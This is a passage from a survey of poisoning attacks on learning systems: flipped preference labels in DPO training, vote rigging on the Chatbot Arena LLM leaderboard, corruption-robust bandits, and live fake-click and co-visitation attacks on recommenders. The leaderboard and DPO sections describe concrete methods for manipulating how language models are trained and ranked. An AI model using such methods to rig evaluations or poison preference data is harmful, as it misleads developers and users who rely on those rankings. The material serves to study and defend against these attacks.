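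Their main tests flipped 48,000 of 160,000 labels, or 30%, which they call a severe stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each model's answer probabilities were from those of a model trained on genuine labels. It is zero when the probabilities are identical. When the attacker flipped the labels with the longest vectors, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the softer method and 0.018 for Trim-K. This is the most favourable case for Trim-K, because Trim-K then removes exactly the flipped labels.

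Trimming helped much less against the greedy targeted attack. With a penalty that kept the parameters close to their starting values, trimming reduced the divergence by 9%, from 0.1296 to 0.1176. In further tests on three datasets, both methods with this penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were false. With fewer false labels, the loss of genuine data and the penalty could do more harm than the attack.

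### Adding votes to a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by votes. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes. Anyone can add a vote, but changing another user's vote requires access to the stored data.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulate an attacker who promotes one model. The attacker first has to recognize its answers. Simply asking "Who are you?" often works, but the site discards votes when an answer reveals a model's name. A simple classifier based on word counts identified most models with over 95% accuracy on well-chosen prompts. The attacker votes only when the target seems to be one of the two models:

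| Target model | Change in rank | Existing votes | Added votes | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd to 1st | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The added votes equal 2% to 7% of each model's existing votes. The attacker must also enter about 65 prompts for each vote, because the target rarely appears. If the site allowed each account 100 prompts a day, moving Gemini up one place would take 450 accounts one day.

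Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, reduce the number of prompts by using almost every comparison. The site estimates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also affect the target's rank. For example, the attacker can vote against the model just above the target when it appears. In simulations with about 1.7 million existing votes, a few hundred new ones could improve a model's rank. Min and colleagues point out that their "votes" correspond to Huang and colleagues' prompts, so their few hundred votes should be compared with the 45,000 in the table, not the 696.

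A change in rank can also make the change in scores look larger than it is. On the scale Min and colleagues use, a model that leads another by five points should win only 50.7% of the votes between them. A few votes can reverse that lead, although the two models remain almost equally popular. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) finds that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the top of a ranking. Larger changes in rank take more votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), up to 10,000 strategic votes, about 10% of the total, raised some models by as many as 20 places, but models already near the top were harder to move.

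Adding a vote, like adding a click, has less effect than flipping one. If A leads B by 520 votes to 480, an attacker can put B ahead by flipping 21 votes, but would need to add 41 votes for B or remove 41 for A. An attacker limited to 1,000 flips can therefore change the vote difference about twice as much as one limited to 1,000 added votes.

A leaderboard also recovers from false votes more easily than a bandit, because a bandit seldom shows arms with low estimates. Chatbot Arena keeps selecting lower-ranked models for comparison, so genuine votes dilute the false ones. According to Huang and colleagues, the site had bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users before their study, and was adding logins and further bot checks. Its operators told the researchers they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

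## Learners designed to tolerate false feedback

The dueling bandit algorithm in the previous section limits the damage from flipped preferences by allowing for a certain number of them. Similar algorithms exist for clicks and other rewards. They have proven upper bounds on regret that depend on the corruption level $C$, the total change to the rewards over all rounds.

### What counts towards the corruption level

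Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, study an attacker who must act before the algorithm picks. Each visitor has a genuine reward for every article, including those the page doesn't show. The attacker sees all these rewards and the probability of each pick, and can change any of them. Only the largest change in each round counts:

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a\,|\tilde r_t(a)-r_t(a)|,$$

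where $r_t(a)$ is the genuine reward and $\tilde r_t(a)$ the false one. In *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker sees the pick $a_t$ first, and only the change to that article's reward counts:

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\tilde r_t(a_t)-r_t(a_t)|.$$

Suppose an attacker wants to hide all clicks on an article that 6% of visitors would click, and the page shows it in one round out of 20. Over 1,000 rounds, the article appears about 50 times and gets three clicks. An attacker who sees the pick deletes those three, so $C$ is 3. A blind attacker must act before the pick, so it has to change the article's reward for all 60 visitors who would have clicked it, and $C$ is 60.

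The blind version fits attacks that use fake visits. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of a bot that searches for terms that trigger a competitor's advertisement and then doesn't click on it. The bot must search before it sees which advertisement appears. An attacker who edits rewards in transit, as in Jun and colleagues' attacks, sees the learner's pick before changing the reward.

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) explains why the order of moves matters so much. An attacker who sees the pick has to lower the best article's reward only when the page shows that article, so the total change to rewards can grow as slowly as $\log T$. A blind attacker has to lower that reward in every round for the same effect, so the total grows in proportion to $T$. Picking at random therefore protects a learner against blind attackers, but not against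 attackers who see the pick.

### Wider error margins

Lykouris and colleagues start from an algorithm called active arm elimination. It shows all the articles in rotation and calculates an error margin for each article's average. When one article's average falls below another's by more than their two margins combined, the algorithm drops the lower one and never shows it again. An attacker can therefore defeat the algorithm by making the best article look bad early on.

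If the designer knows $C$, the remedy is simple. False feedback totalling $C$ can shift an average of $n$ rewards by at most $C/n$, so the algorithm adds this to the usual margin:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{C}{n}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm then never drops the best article. But the wider margins delay every decision, even if nobody attacks. On a page with two articles whose click rates differ by two percentage points, with a million visits and $\delta=0.05$, the formula implies:

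| False clicks planned for | Displays of each article before the page drops the worse one | Clicks lost without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 182,000 | 3,600 |
| 1,000 | 354,000 | 7,100 |
| 10,000 | more than the million visits allow | 10,000 |

If the page is designed to tolerate more than about 2,000 false clicks, it splits all one million visits equally between the two articles. It then resists the attack only because it never uses what it has learned from clicks to choose which article to show.

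### Slower layers for an unknown amount of corruption

A designer usually doesn't know $C$. Lykouris and colleagues therefore run about $\log_2 T$ copies of the elimination algorithm, which they call layers. In each round the learner chooses a layer at random, using layer $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and only that layer learns from the reward. A layer used in one round out of 1,024 receives on average 1/1,024 of the false feedback, or about one false click if $C$ is 1,000. When a layer drops an article, all the layers used more often drop it too.

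This protection makes learning much slower. Over a million visits, the layer that can tolerate 1,000 false clicks learns from only about 1,000 visits. With two articles, it gets about 500 displays of each, far too few to reliably detect a gap of two percentage points.

The regret is at most of order

$$\sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{KC\log(KT/\delta)+\log T}{\Delta_a}\,\log(KT/\delta),$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the amount by which article $a$ trails the best article $a^*$. Because $C$ is multiplied by $K/\Delta_a$ and two logarithms, the bound grows very quickly. In the two-article example, one false click adds about 30,600 to it, even without the unstated constant. A page that always showed the worse article would lose only 20,000 clicks over the same million visits.

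The layers also depend on the attacker not seeing which article the page displays before deciding whether to falsify the feedback. An attacker who saw the page display an article that the faster layers had already dropped would know that a slower layer had picked it, and could save the false feedback for those rounds.

### Giving bad articles another chance

In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) also assume a blind attacker and an unknown $C$, but their algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an article. It divides the rounds into epochs, most about four times as long as the one before. At the start of each epoch, it estimates how far each article trails the leader, using only data from the previous epoch. It then picks articles at random, with probability inversely proportional to the square of the estimated gap. An article that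 seems to trail by 0.2 is shown a quarter as often as one that seems to trail by 0.1.

If the false feedback in an epoch of $N$ rounds totals $C$, it shifts an estimate by at most about $2C/N$ beyond ordinary noise. The next epoch is at most $4K$ times as long, so the extra loss there is at most of order $KC$. The algorithm then discards the false data. An indirect influence remains, because the estimates affect later display rates, but it shrinks by a factor of eight per epoch. The regret is at most of order

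$$KC+L\,\log T\sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{1}{\Delta_a},\qquad\text{where } L=\log\frac{K\log T}{\delta}.$$

The amount of false feedback, $C$, now adds to the usual regret instead of multiplying it. In the hardest case for ordinary bandits, where the reward gaps are about $\sqrt{K/T}$, the two terms are equal when $C$ is about $\sqrt{T/K}$. For 20 articles and a million visits, that is about 224 false clicks, ignoring constants and logarithms.

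BARBAR's constants are too large for a page with a million visits. Its first epoch shows each article $1024\ln(8K\log_2T/\delta)$ times. With 20 articles and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 11,300 times each, or 227,000 displays in total. If all the click rates are low, the second epoch takes another 906,000 visits and again shows every article equally often. The page would then show articles at random for the whole million visits. With two articles and a gap of two percentage points, it would start to favour the better one only after about 25 million visits. An engineer could use a smaller constant, but the proof would no longer apply.

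### The price of steering a robust learner

No algorithm can avoid a loss of order $C$. Lykouris and colleagues describe a page with two articles, one that every visitor would click and one that nobody would. If an attacker makes them look identical for the first $C$ rounds, the learner has no basis for choosing between them and loses $C/2$ clicks on average.

Wang and colleagues prove that an attacker who sees the picks can always cause a loss of order $KC$. Suppose one article out of 20 always gets a click and the others never do. The attacker has to delete a click only when the page shows the good article. If the page tries all 20 equally often, $C$ deletions hide the good article for about $20C$ rounds. The extra factor of $K$ does not apply to an attacker who doesn't see the picks if the designer knows $C$.

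These results also determine how much false feedback it takes to steer a robust learner. Suppose its regret is at most $R+cC$, where $R$ is the limit without false feedback. An attacker who forces it to show an article that trails the best one by $\Delta$ in nearly every round causes regret of about $\Delta T$. Therefore

$$\Delta T\le R+cC,\qquad\text{so}\qquad C\ge\frac{\Delta T-R}{c}.$$

For $\Delta=0.02$ and a million visits, $\Delta T$ is 20,000. If $R$ is 5,000 and $c$ is 1, the attacker needs a $C$ of at least 15,000, or 1.5% of the largest possible total for clicks. If $c$ is 20, the minimum falls to 750.

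The minimum grows in proportion to $T$, whereas attacks on ordinary UCB can succeed with a total that grows logarithmically. The next table compares the two for a target with a 4% click-through rate and rivals at 6%. The UCB rows count the clicks deleted by an attacker who removes every click on the rivals, with the formula and $\sigma=1/2$ from the section on click attacks. The other rows use $R=\sqrt{KT}$ and $c=K$, the form of a bound that Wang and colleagues prove for a learner whose designer knows $C$, without constants or logarithms:

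| | 1 million visits | 100 million visits |
|---|---|---|
| UCB, 2 articles: clicks deleted | 900 | 1,500 |
| Robust learner, 2 articles: minimum $C$ | 9,300 | 993,000 |
| UCB, 20 articles: clicks deleted | 16,400 | 28,600 |
| Robust learner, 20 articles: minimum $C$ | 780 | 98,000 |

With two articles, the guaranteed minimum is about ten times the amount used against UCB over a million visits, and about 660 times over 100 million. With 20 articles, it stays below the UCB figure until about 27 million visits. The theorem only rules out attacks below the minimum, and a real attack might need far more, so the lower minimum doesn't show that the robust learner is easier to steer on smaller sites.

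The guarantee also offers no protection when the target is nearly as good as the best article. With 20 articles and a million visits, $R$ alone exceeds $\Delta T$ if the target trails the best article by less than 0.45 percentage points. The page could then show the target to every visitor without violating the bound.

The bounds in the robust rows apply when the designer has planned for at least that much corruption. Wang and colleagues obtain their bound with the wider margins that Lykouris and colleagues proposed, and show that these also work against an attacker who sees the learner's picks, because they don't depend on random choices. But planning for more corruption makes the learner perform worse even when nobody attacks.

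### Learners that describe items by numbers

For recommenders that use one set of weights for all items, *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* gives an algorithm called Robust Phased Elimination, which also works in epochs:

1. It selects a small group of items whose rewards are enough to estimate all the weights accurately.
2. It shows each item in the group at least a minimum number of times and averages the rewards for that item.
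3. It estimates the weights from these averages and drops every item whose predicted reward trails the best by more than a margin that includes $C$.
4. It doubles the basic epoch length and starts again, without using the old rewards.

The minimum number of displays prevents an attacker from distorting the weights through an item with only a few records. If the designer knows $C$, the regret with $k$ items and $d$ numbers per description is at most of order

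$$\sqrt{dT\log(k/\delta)}+d^{3/2}\,C\log T,$$

apart from factors of order $\log\log(dT)$.

With 20 items, six numbers per description, a million rounds and $\delta=0.05$, the first term is about 6,000 and each false click adds about 200. For a gap of 0.02, the guaranteed minimum is only 69 false clicks, ignoring constants. Wang, Xu and Wang's attack on this algorithm used a total change of order $T^{4/5}$, or about 63,000 over a million rounds. Much of the difference may be because the proven minimum is lower than the true one, but their attacker also had to learn the weights.

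Later algorithms reduce the dependence on $d$. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, credit He and colleagues (2022) with an algorithm whose regret bound is of order $d\sqrt T+dC$. The algorithm gives less weight to records it is uncertain about, as the dueling bandit algorithm does with unusual comparisons. The lower bound has the same form, so only logarithmic factors can still be improved.

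Di and Gu study a harder case, in which the genuine rewards may also change from round to round in ways designed to mislead the learner. Algorithms for such rewards usually divide each reward by the probability of picking that item, to make up for the rounds in which they didn't pick it. If the learner picks an item 1% of the time, a false click on it counts as 100. An attacker who sees the picks can wait for rounds in which the learner picks an unlikely item. Di and Gu's algorithm instead uses a number for each item to limit how far false feedback can move its estimate, and this number doesn't depend directly on the probability of picking the item.

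For $K$ items, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}+dC$, apart from logarithmic factors. For general sets of items, the first term becomes $d\sqrt T$, compared with $\sqrt{d^3T}$ in the best earlier result. With $d=6$ and a million rounds, these two terms are 6,000 and about 14,700. The designer must know $C$. The method for general sets is too slow to run in practice because it replaces the set with a list whose length grows exponentially with $d$.

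The logarithmic factors still matter for a site of moderate size. With 20 items, six numbers per description and $\delta=0.05$, they raise the first term to about 43,000 at a million rounds. For a gap of 0.02, the guarantee rules out a complete takeover only after about 6 million rounds, even if the unstated constant is 1.

### Low regret on clean data limits robustness

A learner with low regret on clean data can take less false feedback to attack if the attacker sees its picks. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* proves that if an algorithm guarantees regret of at most $R_0$ on clean data, where $R_0 \le T/16$, then in some cases false feedback totalling $2R_0$ makes its regret grow in proportion to $T$.

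The argument compares two pages that look the same to the learner. On the honest page, visitors click article A 4% of the time and article B 2% of the time. On the attacked page, they click B 6% of the time, but the attacker deletes two thirds of those clicks, so B again appears to get 2%. If the learner loses at most $R_0$ clicks on the honest page, it can show B at most $R_0/0.02$ times there, and the same limit applies on the attacked page because the learner can't tell the two apart. The attacker deletes 0.04 clicks per display of B on average, so the total is at most $2R_0$. B is the better article on the attacked page, so the learner loses 0.02 clicks every time it shows A there.

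Suppose a designer wants a page with a million visits to withstand 10,000 deleted clicks. An algorithm that loses no more than 5,000 clicks on the honest page will fail, because the attacker can make it show A in at least 750,000 visits. An algorithm that withstands the attack must therefore lose more than 5,000 clicks on the honest page, which means showing the worse article there in more than a quarter of visits. A designer who knows $C$ can work out how much to give up, but can't avoid the loss.

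Wang and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{KT}+KC^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, and prove that a learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ on clean data can't avoid the square on $C$. So if the designer doesn't know $C$ and wants regret of order $\sqrt T$ on clean data, false feedback of order $\sqrt T$ can be enough to defeat the learner. With 20 articles, a million visits and a gap of 0.02, the guaranteed minimum number of false clicks an attack needs falls from about 780 to 28.

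The regret bound for the version of Robust Phased Elimination that handles an unknown $C$ also has a $C^2$ term. With six numbers per description ($d=6$), its main theorem applies only after about 65 million rounds, even if just one click is flipped. A looser version of the bound holds for any $C$, but its last term is of order $C^2d^2\log^2T$. For one flipped click and a million rounds, that term is about 6,900, ignoring constant factors.

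A blind attacker doesn't have this advantage. To disguise B, it would have to delete two thirds of the clicks B would get from all one million visitors, including those who see A, so $C$ would be 40,000 by the blind measure. This is why BARBAR can combine low regret on clean data with a linear term in $C$. An operator who chooses BARBAR for this guarantee is assuming that nobody can edit clicks after seeing what the page displayed.

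Differences between visitors may also help. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* studies a greedy learner, which always shows the item with the highest predicted reward and never explores on purpose. If the contexts vary enough at random, this learner has low regret on clean data and loses an amount proportional to $C$ under attack, without knowing $C$. The changing contexts keep giving it information about all the weights, so an attacker can't rely on the learner to stop collecting evidence. It is uncertain whether a real site's contexts vary enough, given how much the Yahoo contexts overlap.

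### Checking some of the rewards

All these limits assume that the learner must rely only on rewards that may be false. Rangi and colleagues let the learner spend resources in any round it chooses to get the true reward, for example through a secure connection or an audit.

Their simplest method, Secure-ETC, tries the articles and checks every reward until it has identified the best one with at most a $1/T$ chance of error. It then shows that article for the rest of the $T$ rounds and ignores all further feedback. The attacker can't change the checked rewards, and changing the unchecked ones has no effect, so the regret is of order $\sum_i\log T/\Delta_i$, the usual logarithmic rate, no matter how many unchecked rewards the attacker changes.

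The expected number of checks is at most of order

$$\sum_{i\neq i^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

Rangi and colleagues prove that every algorithm with logarithmic regret needs a number of checks that grows at least logarithmically with the number of visits. Small gaps between click rates make this number large. For a gap of $\Delta=0.02$ and a million visits, the formula gives about 34,500 checks per worse article, ignoring constant factors. With 19 worse articles, that is about 656,000 checks, or two thirds of all visits. Over 100 million visits, the total rises only to 875,000, or 0.9% of visits. Verification is therefore much more practical for a large site whose articles stay online for a long time than for a news page that replaces its articles every few hours.

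Secure-ETC also can't detect changes in readers' tastes after it has chosen. A second method, Secure-UCB, keeps mixing exploration and exploitation, and it too needs on the order of $\log T$ checks.

If the operator can check feedback only $B$ times and the attacker can change all the unchecked feedback, any learner must in some cases have regret of at least $cT\sqrt{K/B}$, where $c$ is a constant. Halving this bound takes four times as many checks. If each check counts the same as one lost click, the regret plus the number of checks is at least of order $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case.

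Rangi and colleagues' Secure-BARBAR is designed for a limited number of checks and a blind attacker. It checks the first $B/K$ displays of each article and keeps their average. If a later average differs from the checked one by more than an error margin, the algorithm moves it to the edge of the margin. Apart from logarithms and factors that depend on $K$, its regret grows with the smaller of $C$ and $T/\sqrt B$. Once $C$ exceeds $T/\sqrt B$, more false feedback therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee.

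The error margin is wide relative to the click rate when clicks are rare. With 20 articles and 10,000 checks, each article gets 500 checks, and the margin is more than six percentage points at 95% confidence. An attacker could reduce an article's recorded click rate from 6% to zero and stay within that margin. A margin of about one percentage point would take about 18,000 checks per article, or 369,000 in all.

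Rangi and colleagues outline a similar method, for a known $C$, against attackers who see the learner's picks. They leave open whether limited checking can do as well when $C$ is unknown.

A check has to detect the kind of falsehood the attacker uses. Comparing a stored click with the web server's original request can reveal that somebody edited the log, but not that a bot sent the request, because the stored click would still match it.

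### Tests on neural bandits

Many newer recommenders use a neural network to predict rewards from contexts. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) tests an attack called AdvBandit on five contextual learners, including two designed to resist corruption. R-NeuralUCB gives less weight to records that are unusual according to its network, and RobustBandit is based on a linear model.

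AdvBandit changes the contexts but not the rewards. The attacker trains an imitation of the learner on the genuine contexts and the learner's picks, then uses it to choose which rounds to attack and to find small context changes that should make the learner pick a bad item. The attacker also tries to keep the changed contexts looking ordinary, which makes R-NeuralUCB's defence less effective.

The standard test has 5,000 rounds, of which the attacker changes up to 200, or 4%. This budget counts attacked rounds, so it isn't comparable with $C$, which adds up changes to rewards. In the test on restaurant ratings from Yelp, each round offers ten items, only one of which earns a reward. Telikani and Gandomi report these success rates on the attacked rounds:

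| Learner | Designed to resist corruption? | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | No | 78.8% |
| Neural-LinUCB | No | 76.6% |
| NeuralTS (Thompson sampling) | No | 66.0% |
| RobustBandit | Yes | 58.2% |
| R-NeuralUCB | Yes | 53.4% |

The two robust learners did better than the others, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time. Random picks also seem to have helped, since Thompson sampling did better than the two UCB learners.

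Larger budgets cost R-NeuralUCB more:

| Attacked rounds | Regret under AdvBandit | Regret under the best other attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 112 | 59 |
| 100 | 200 | 126 |
| 200 | 393 | 231 |
| 400 | 703 | 461 |

Between 50 and 400 attacked rounds, regret rises by about 1.7 per additional attacked round. A single wrong pick can add at most 1, so some of the increase must have come from rounds that the attacker left alone. The changed contexts apparently also misled the learner's picks in later rounds.

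These figures are not very reliable. For the same learner, data and budget, Telikani and Gandomi report regret of 393, 573 and 673 in different tables, and a success rate of 53.4% in the text but 42% in the tables. They also report that attacking every round succeeded 51% of the time and caused regret of 721. If success means that the learner picked an item without a reward, success in 51% of nearly 5,000 rounds should cause regret of well over 2,000.

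R-NeuralUCB remained useful under attack. Even the highest of the three figures, 673, is far below the regret of about 4,500 from picking among the ten items at random. In one comparison, regret was only 134 when the contexts were changed at random, so most of the 673 probably came from the attacker's choice of changes rather than the learner's ordinary mistakes.

If an attacker makes one reader look like another, the recommender will show that reader the wrong article even if its estimates are perfect. Better protection against false rewards would therefore not fully solve this problem.

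## From theoretical budgets to deployed systems

Papers on bandit poisoning often use news pages, shops and advertising as examples, and a reader may conclude that real recommenders are insecure. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The product learns from feedback with an algorithm like those in the papers.
2. An outsider can supply as much false feedback as the attack needs.
3. The learner gives false feedback as much weight as genuine feedback.
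4. The operator's filters miss it.
5. The effect outlasts the genuine feedback that arrives later.

Theorems about how much false feedback an attack needs mostly assume the first four. Evidence for these assumptions has to come from real systems, and much of what is public is about ten years old.

### A news page that learned from clicks

MSN, a large site, used a contextual bandit. Agarwal and Langford report that clicks rose 26% after the January 2016 launch, while Microsoft lists a 25% rise on a project page. Smaller customers used the same Microsoft software. TrackRevenue, which chooses landing pages for in-app advertisements, ran an epsilon-greedy bandit without contexts before adopting it.

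Even on MSN, the algorithm controlled less than the papers assume. According to Agarwal and colleagues, editors selected the few dozen articles it could choose from and could lock a story in place during breaking news. An outsider could therefore promote only an article that an editor had already accepted. Shops and video sites are more exposed in this respect because almost anyone can add an item. But MSN used clicks on the most prominent slot to choose articles for every slot, so false clicks there could affect an article's placement in all of them.

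MSN could have checked a click at several points before the learner used it. A browser's report had to carry the identifier of a logged decision, so a report with an invented identifier would not match any logged decision. Each record was held for ten minutes so that the learner would not favour articles that people click quickly. This delay would also have given a filter time to examine the reports.

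Agarwal and colleagues describe no filter for fake clicks at any of these points. They were mainly concerned with accidental errors, which can be severe. In one simulated bug, the training data included a feature that revealed which article the page had picked, and the resulting policy looked 8.7 times better in training than in testing.

Their monitoring would not have caught false clicks either. It estimates from the log how many clicks the current policy and some simple alternatives would get, so that an operator can switch back if the policy does badly. An article with many false clicks would look successful, because the monitoring uses the same records as the learner.

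### How many visits must be fake

The log also shows how much weight a false click carries. To estimate the click-through rate of any rule $\pi$ for picking articles, Agarwal and colleagues calculate

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}\;r_t}{p_t}.$$

The sum includes only visits where the rule would have picked the article the page displayed. Dividing the reward $r_t$ by $p_t$, the probability of the pick, gives rare picks more weight, as in the algorithms for changing rewards.

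On a page with 20 articles and MSN's 33% exploration rate, an article that appears only through exploration has a 1.65% chance of being shown on each visit. A click on it therefore counts as about 61 clicks, but a fake visitor needs about 61 visits on average before the article appears. These effects cancel, so a fake visitor who clicks only this article adds as much to its estimate, on average, as if the page had shown it on every visit.

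This gives a simple rule. Suppose that the best article's click-through rate is higher than the target's by $d$, and that there are $N$ genuine visits and $V$ fake ones. The fake visitors click the target whenever they see it and ignore everything else. The two estimates are equal when

$$V = dN.$$

If visitors click the best article 6% of the time and the target 3% of the time, the attacker needs three fake visits for every 100 genuine ones. The number of fake visits doesn't depend on how often the page displays the target. It grows in proportion to traffic, as in the earlier theorems about attackers who must act before the learner picks, because fake visitors can't change what genuine visitors report.

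The number of fake visits an attack needs depends mostly on the site's size. The website Complex used the same Microsoft service to recommend articles and videos, with about 35,000 events a day. At three fake visits per 100 events, an attacker would need 1,050 a day, which a determined individual might manage. MSN handled thousands of requests per second. Even at 1,000 per second, the attacker would need 2.6 million fake visits a day.

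The rule treats all visitors alike. An attacker who targets one group may need fewer visits, but the fake visitors must resemble that group. MSN had the age, location and past clicks of logged-in visitors, which a fake account can imitate. For other visitors, it had only the location. The Yahoo test suggests that such an attack would also affect visitors outside the group, since two of the three attacks there changed the pick for about half of all visits.

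A site that learns from purchases is harder to attack with fake visits. TrackRevenue's reward was revenue, so a false record had to include either a made-up payment or a real one. If the system checks its records against actual payments, the attacker has to pay for each false record.

### Live tests with fake browsing

*Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang and Gong, 2017) reports tests on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. The attacks targeted lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed", which rely mainly on counts of how often the same person visits two items (co-visits). These lists learn from behaviour that outsiders can fake, though they don't come from a bandit.

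YouTube's published method scored the similarity of videos $i$ and $j$ as

$$s_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{w_i\,w_j},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of co-visits and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the two videos' total views. Dividing by the totals favours unpopular videos. Suppose that the last video on a list has 20,000 views and 400 co-visits with the video the list belongs to. A target with 1,000 views and no co-visits would overtake it after 21 fake ones. In this case a false record has much more effect than a genuine record for a popular video. YouTube limited the problem by excluding videos with very few views.

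For each service, Yang and Gong picked 20 items to promote and 20 to push off other items' lists. They spent about a week estimating what they needed to know about each recommender and then ran the attacks for three weeks. On YouTube they made about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours from a single computer. The average promoted video appeared on the lists of more than 200 other videos, and more than half of the attempts to get onto a list succeeded. Pushing a video off a list took more co-visits, because the attacker had to promote several others above it.

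The 200 videos had more than 600,000 views in total, an average of roughly 3,000 each. These are past views, so they don't show how many people later saw or watched the promoted video. The researchers also avoided very popular videos because those would have needed more fake co-visits than they could make.

The other services were harder to influence. On Yelp, with 3,000 fake co-visits every 12 hours, a promoted restaurant appeared on the lists of just over 20 others. On LinkedIn, Yang and Gong used five real accounts, and a promoted profile appeared on about 15 more lists. Amazon replaced its view-based list with a purchase-based one when a product had sold more than about five units within a certain period. Yang and Gong did not attack purchase-based lists because they would have had to buy the products.

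The YouTube attack made about 9,600 page views a day, counting two per co-visit, which gives a rough idea of what one computer could do in 2017. This rate is nine times what the simple rule requires on Complex, but less than half a percent of what it requires on MSN.

### False activity in real people's histories

Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013), in *Take This Personally*, altered what YouTube, Google and Amazon showed to individual people. When someone visited a web page the attacker controlled, the page made the visitor's browser send false views or searches to the service. The service added these to that person's history and adjusted its recommendations.

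The attack always worked on new YouTube accounts. For each of 100 channels, the promoted videos appeared beside all 114 test videos. The attack also worked for 14 of 22 volunteers with long viewing histories (64%). On Amazon, it got about 78% of 3,200 best-selling products onto the home page's recommendation lists, but it was less effective for products that few people buy.

On Google, the researchers tried to move websites up the search results in two ways. They counted an attack as successful if the website rose at all within the first page of results or moved onto it from a later page. Attacking the short-term memory of recent searches succeeded for 729 of 2,136 websites (34%). Attacking the long-term search history succeeded for 931 of 15,979 (6%), even though the researchers tried 25 sets of search terms for each website and kept the best.

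These attacks affect one person at a time, so an attacker who wants to reach 10,000 people has to alter 10,000 histories, whereas false clicks on a shared bandit can affect visitors the attacker has never had contact with. The experiments are still relevant to bandits, because all three services accepted activity reports that browsers had sent without their users' knowledge. Such reports come from real accounts with long histories, so a filter that looks for new or suspicious accounts would miss them. Xing and colleagues suggest that services accept only requests with a token issued by their own pages. They point out that this would also stop a service from collecting its users' activity on other websites, which some services want to do.

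### What filters catch

The live tests show that some false activity got past the filters of large companies in 2013 and 2017, though the sites had some protection. eBay gave much more weight to visits from registered users, so Yang and Gong had to create ten accounts by hand. Some entries on Yelp's lists never moved, perhaps because their owners had paid for the position.

Ten accounts making 2,400 co-visits every 12 hours average one each every three minutes without a break, which no ordinary shopper does. Yang and Gong suggest limiting how much one account can contribute, which would have forced the attackers to use more accounts. They also suggest looking for unpopular items that suddenly gain many co-visits, and hiding exact view counts. In simulations, rounding the counts to ranges of 2,000 reduced the effect of the attack by about 40%, because the attacker wasted fake visits on items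 that were harder to influence than expected. This fits the live results, in which attacks did better on YouTube, which displayed view counts, than on eBay, which did not, though the two sites differ in many other ways.

Small attacks are hard to filter because false alarms can outnumber the fake visits caught. Suppose a filter flags 90% of fake visits and 1% of genuine ones. If a log has 100,000 genuine visits and 3,000 fake ones, the filter flags 2,700 fake and 1,000 genuine visits, so 73% of its warnings are correct. If the log has only 100 fake visits, the filter flags 90 fake and the same 1,000 genuine visits, so 92% of its warnings are wrong.

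That would be a serious problem if every warning led the site to close an account. If the recommender instead ignores flagged clicks when it learns, it loses only 1% of its genuine data, and the attacker needs ten times as many fake visits for the same effect. The main risk to the operator is that the filter may flag one group of readers more often than others, so that the recommender learns less about what that group likes.

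Paying real people gets around many of these checks. Sherry He and colleagues, whom Zeng and colleagues cite, studied Amazon sellers who refunded reviewers' purchases and sometimes added a commission. The purchase, the account and the reviewer are all real and only the opinion is false, so a check that the purchase took place would not detect the fake review.

Such reviews are also expensive. Amazon passes the purchase price on to the seller, less its fees, which covers most of the refund. The seller still loses the product and the fees, and pays any commission. If these come to $8, $4 and $5, each review costs $17. At that price a seller might buy 100 reviews for an important product, but few would buy the thousands of records that some of the theorems require.

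### How long the effect lasts

In news recommenders, old clicks quickly lose influence. MSN reset its learning rate every day so that new clicks would keep a strong influence. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day's data and left it unchanged, it got 73% as many clicks the next day as a policy trained on that day's data, and 46% as many the day after. Articles and readers' interests had changed, so a false reputation that an attacker created on the first day would also have lost much of its value.

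Forgetting can happen within a day. In another test, the researchers sent the learner the clicks on two popular articles before the other clicks. As new data arrived, the learner gave those two articles less weight, and the policy's estimated performance in training was 1.3 times its performance in testing. With a constant learning rate, which Complex used, the ratio was 1.7. The effect of false clicks should fade in the same way once they stop arriving. However, a learner that adapts quickly also responds quickly to new false clicks.

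Exploration speeds up the recovery. At 1,000 requests per second, a 33% exploration rate on a page with 20 articles gives each article about 1,000 random displays a minute. Suppose fake visits over one hour raise an article's recorded click rate from its true 3% to 6%, and then stop. If the page keeps displaying the article at the same rate, another hour of genuine visits lowers the recorded average to 4.5%. If the false clicks cause the page to display the article more often, the average falls faster.

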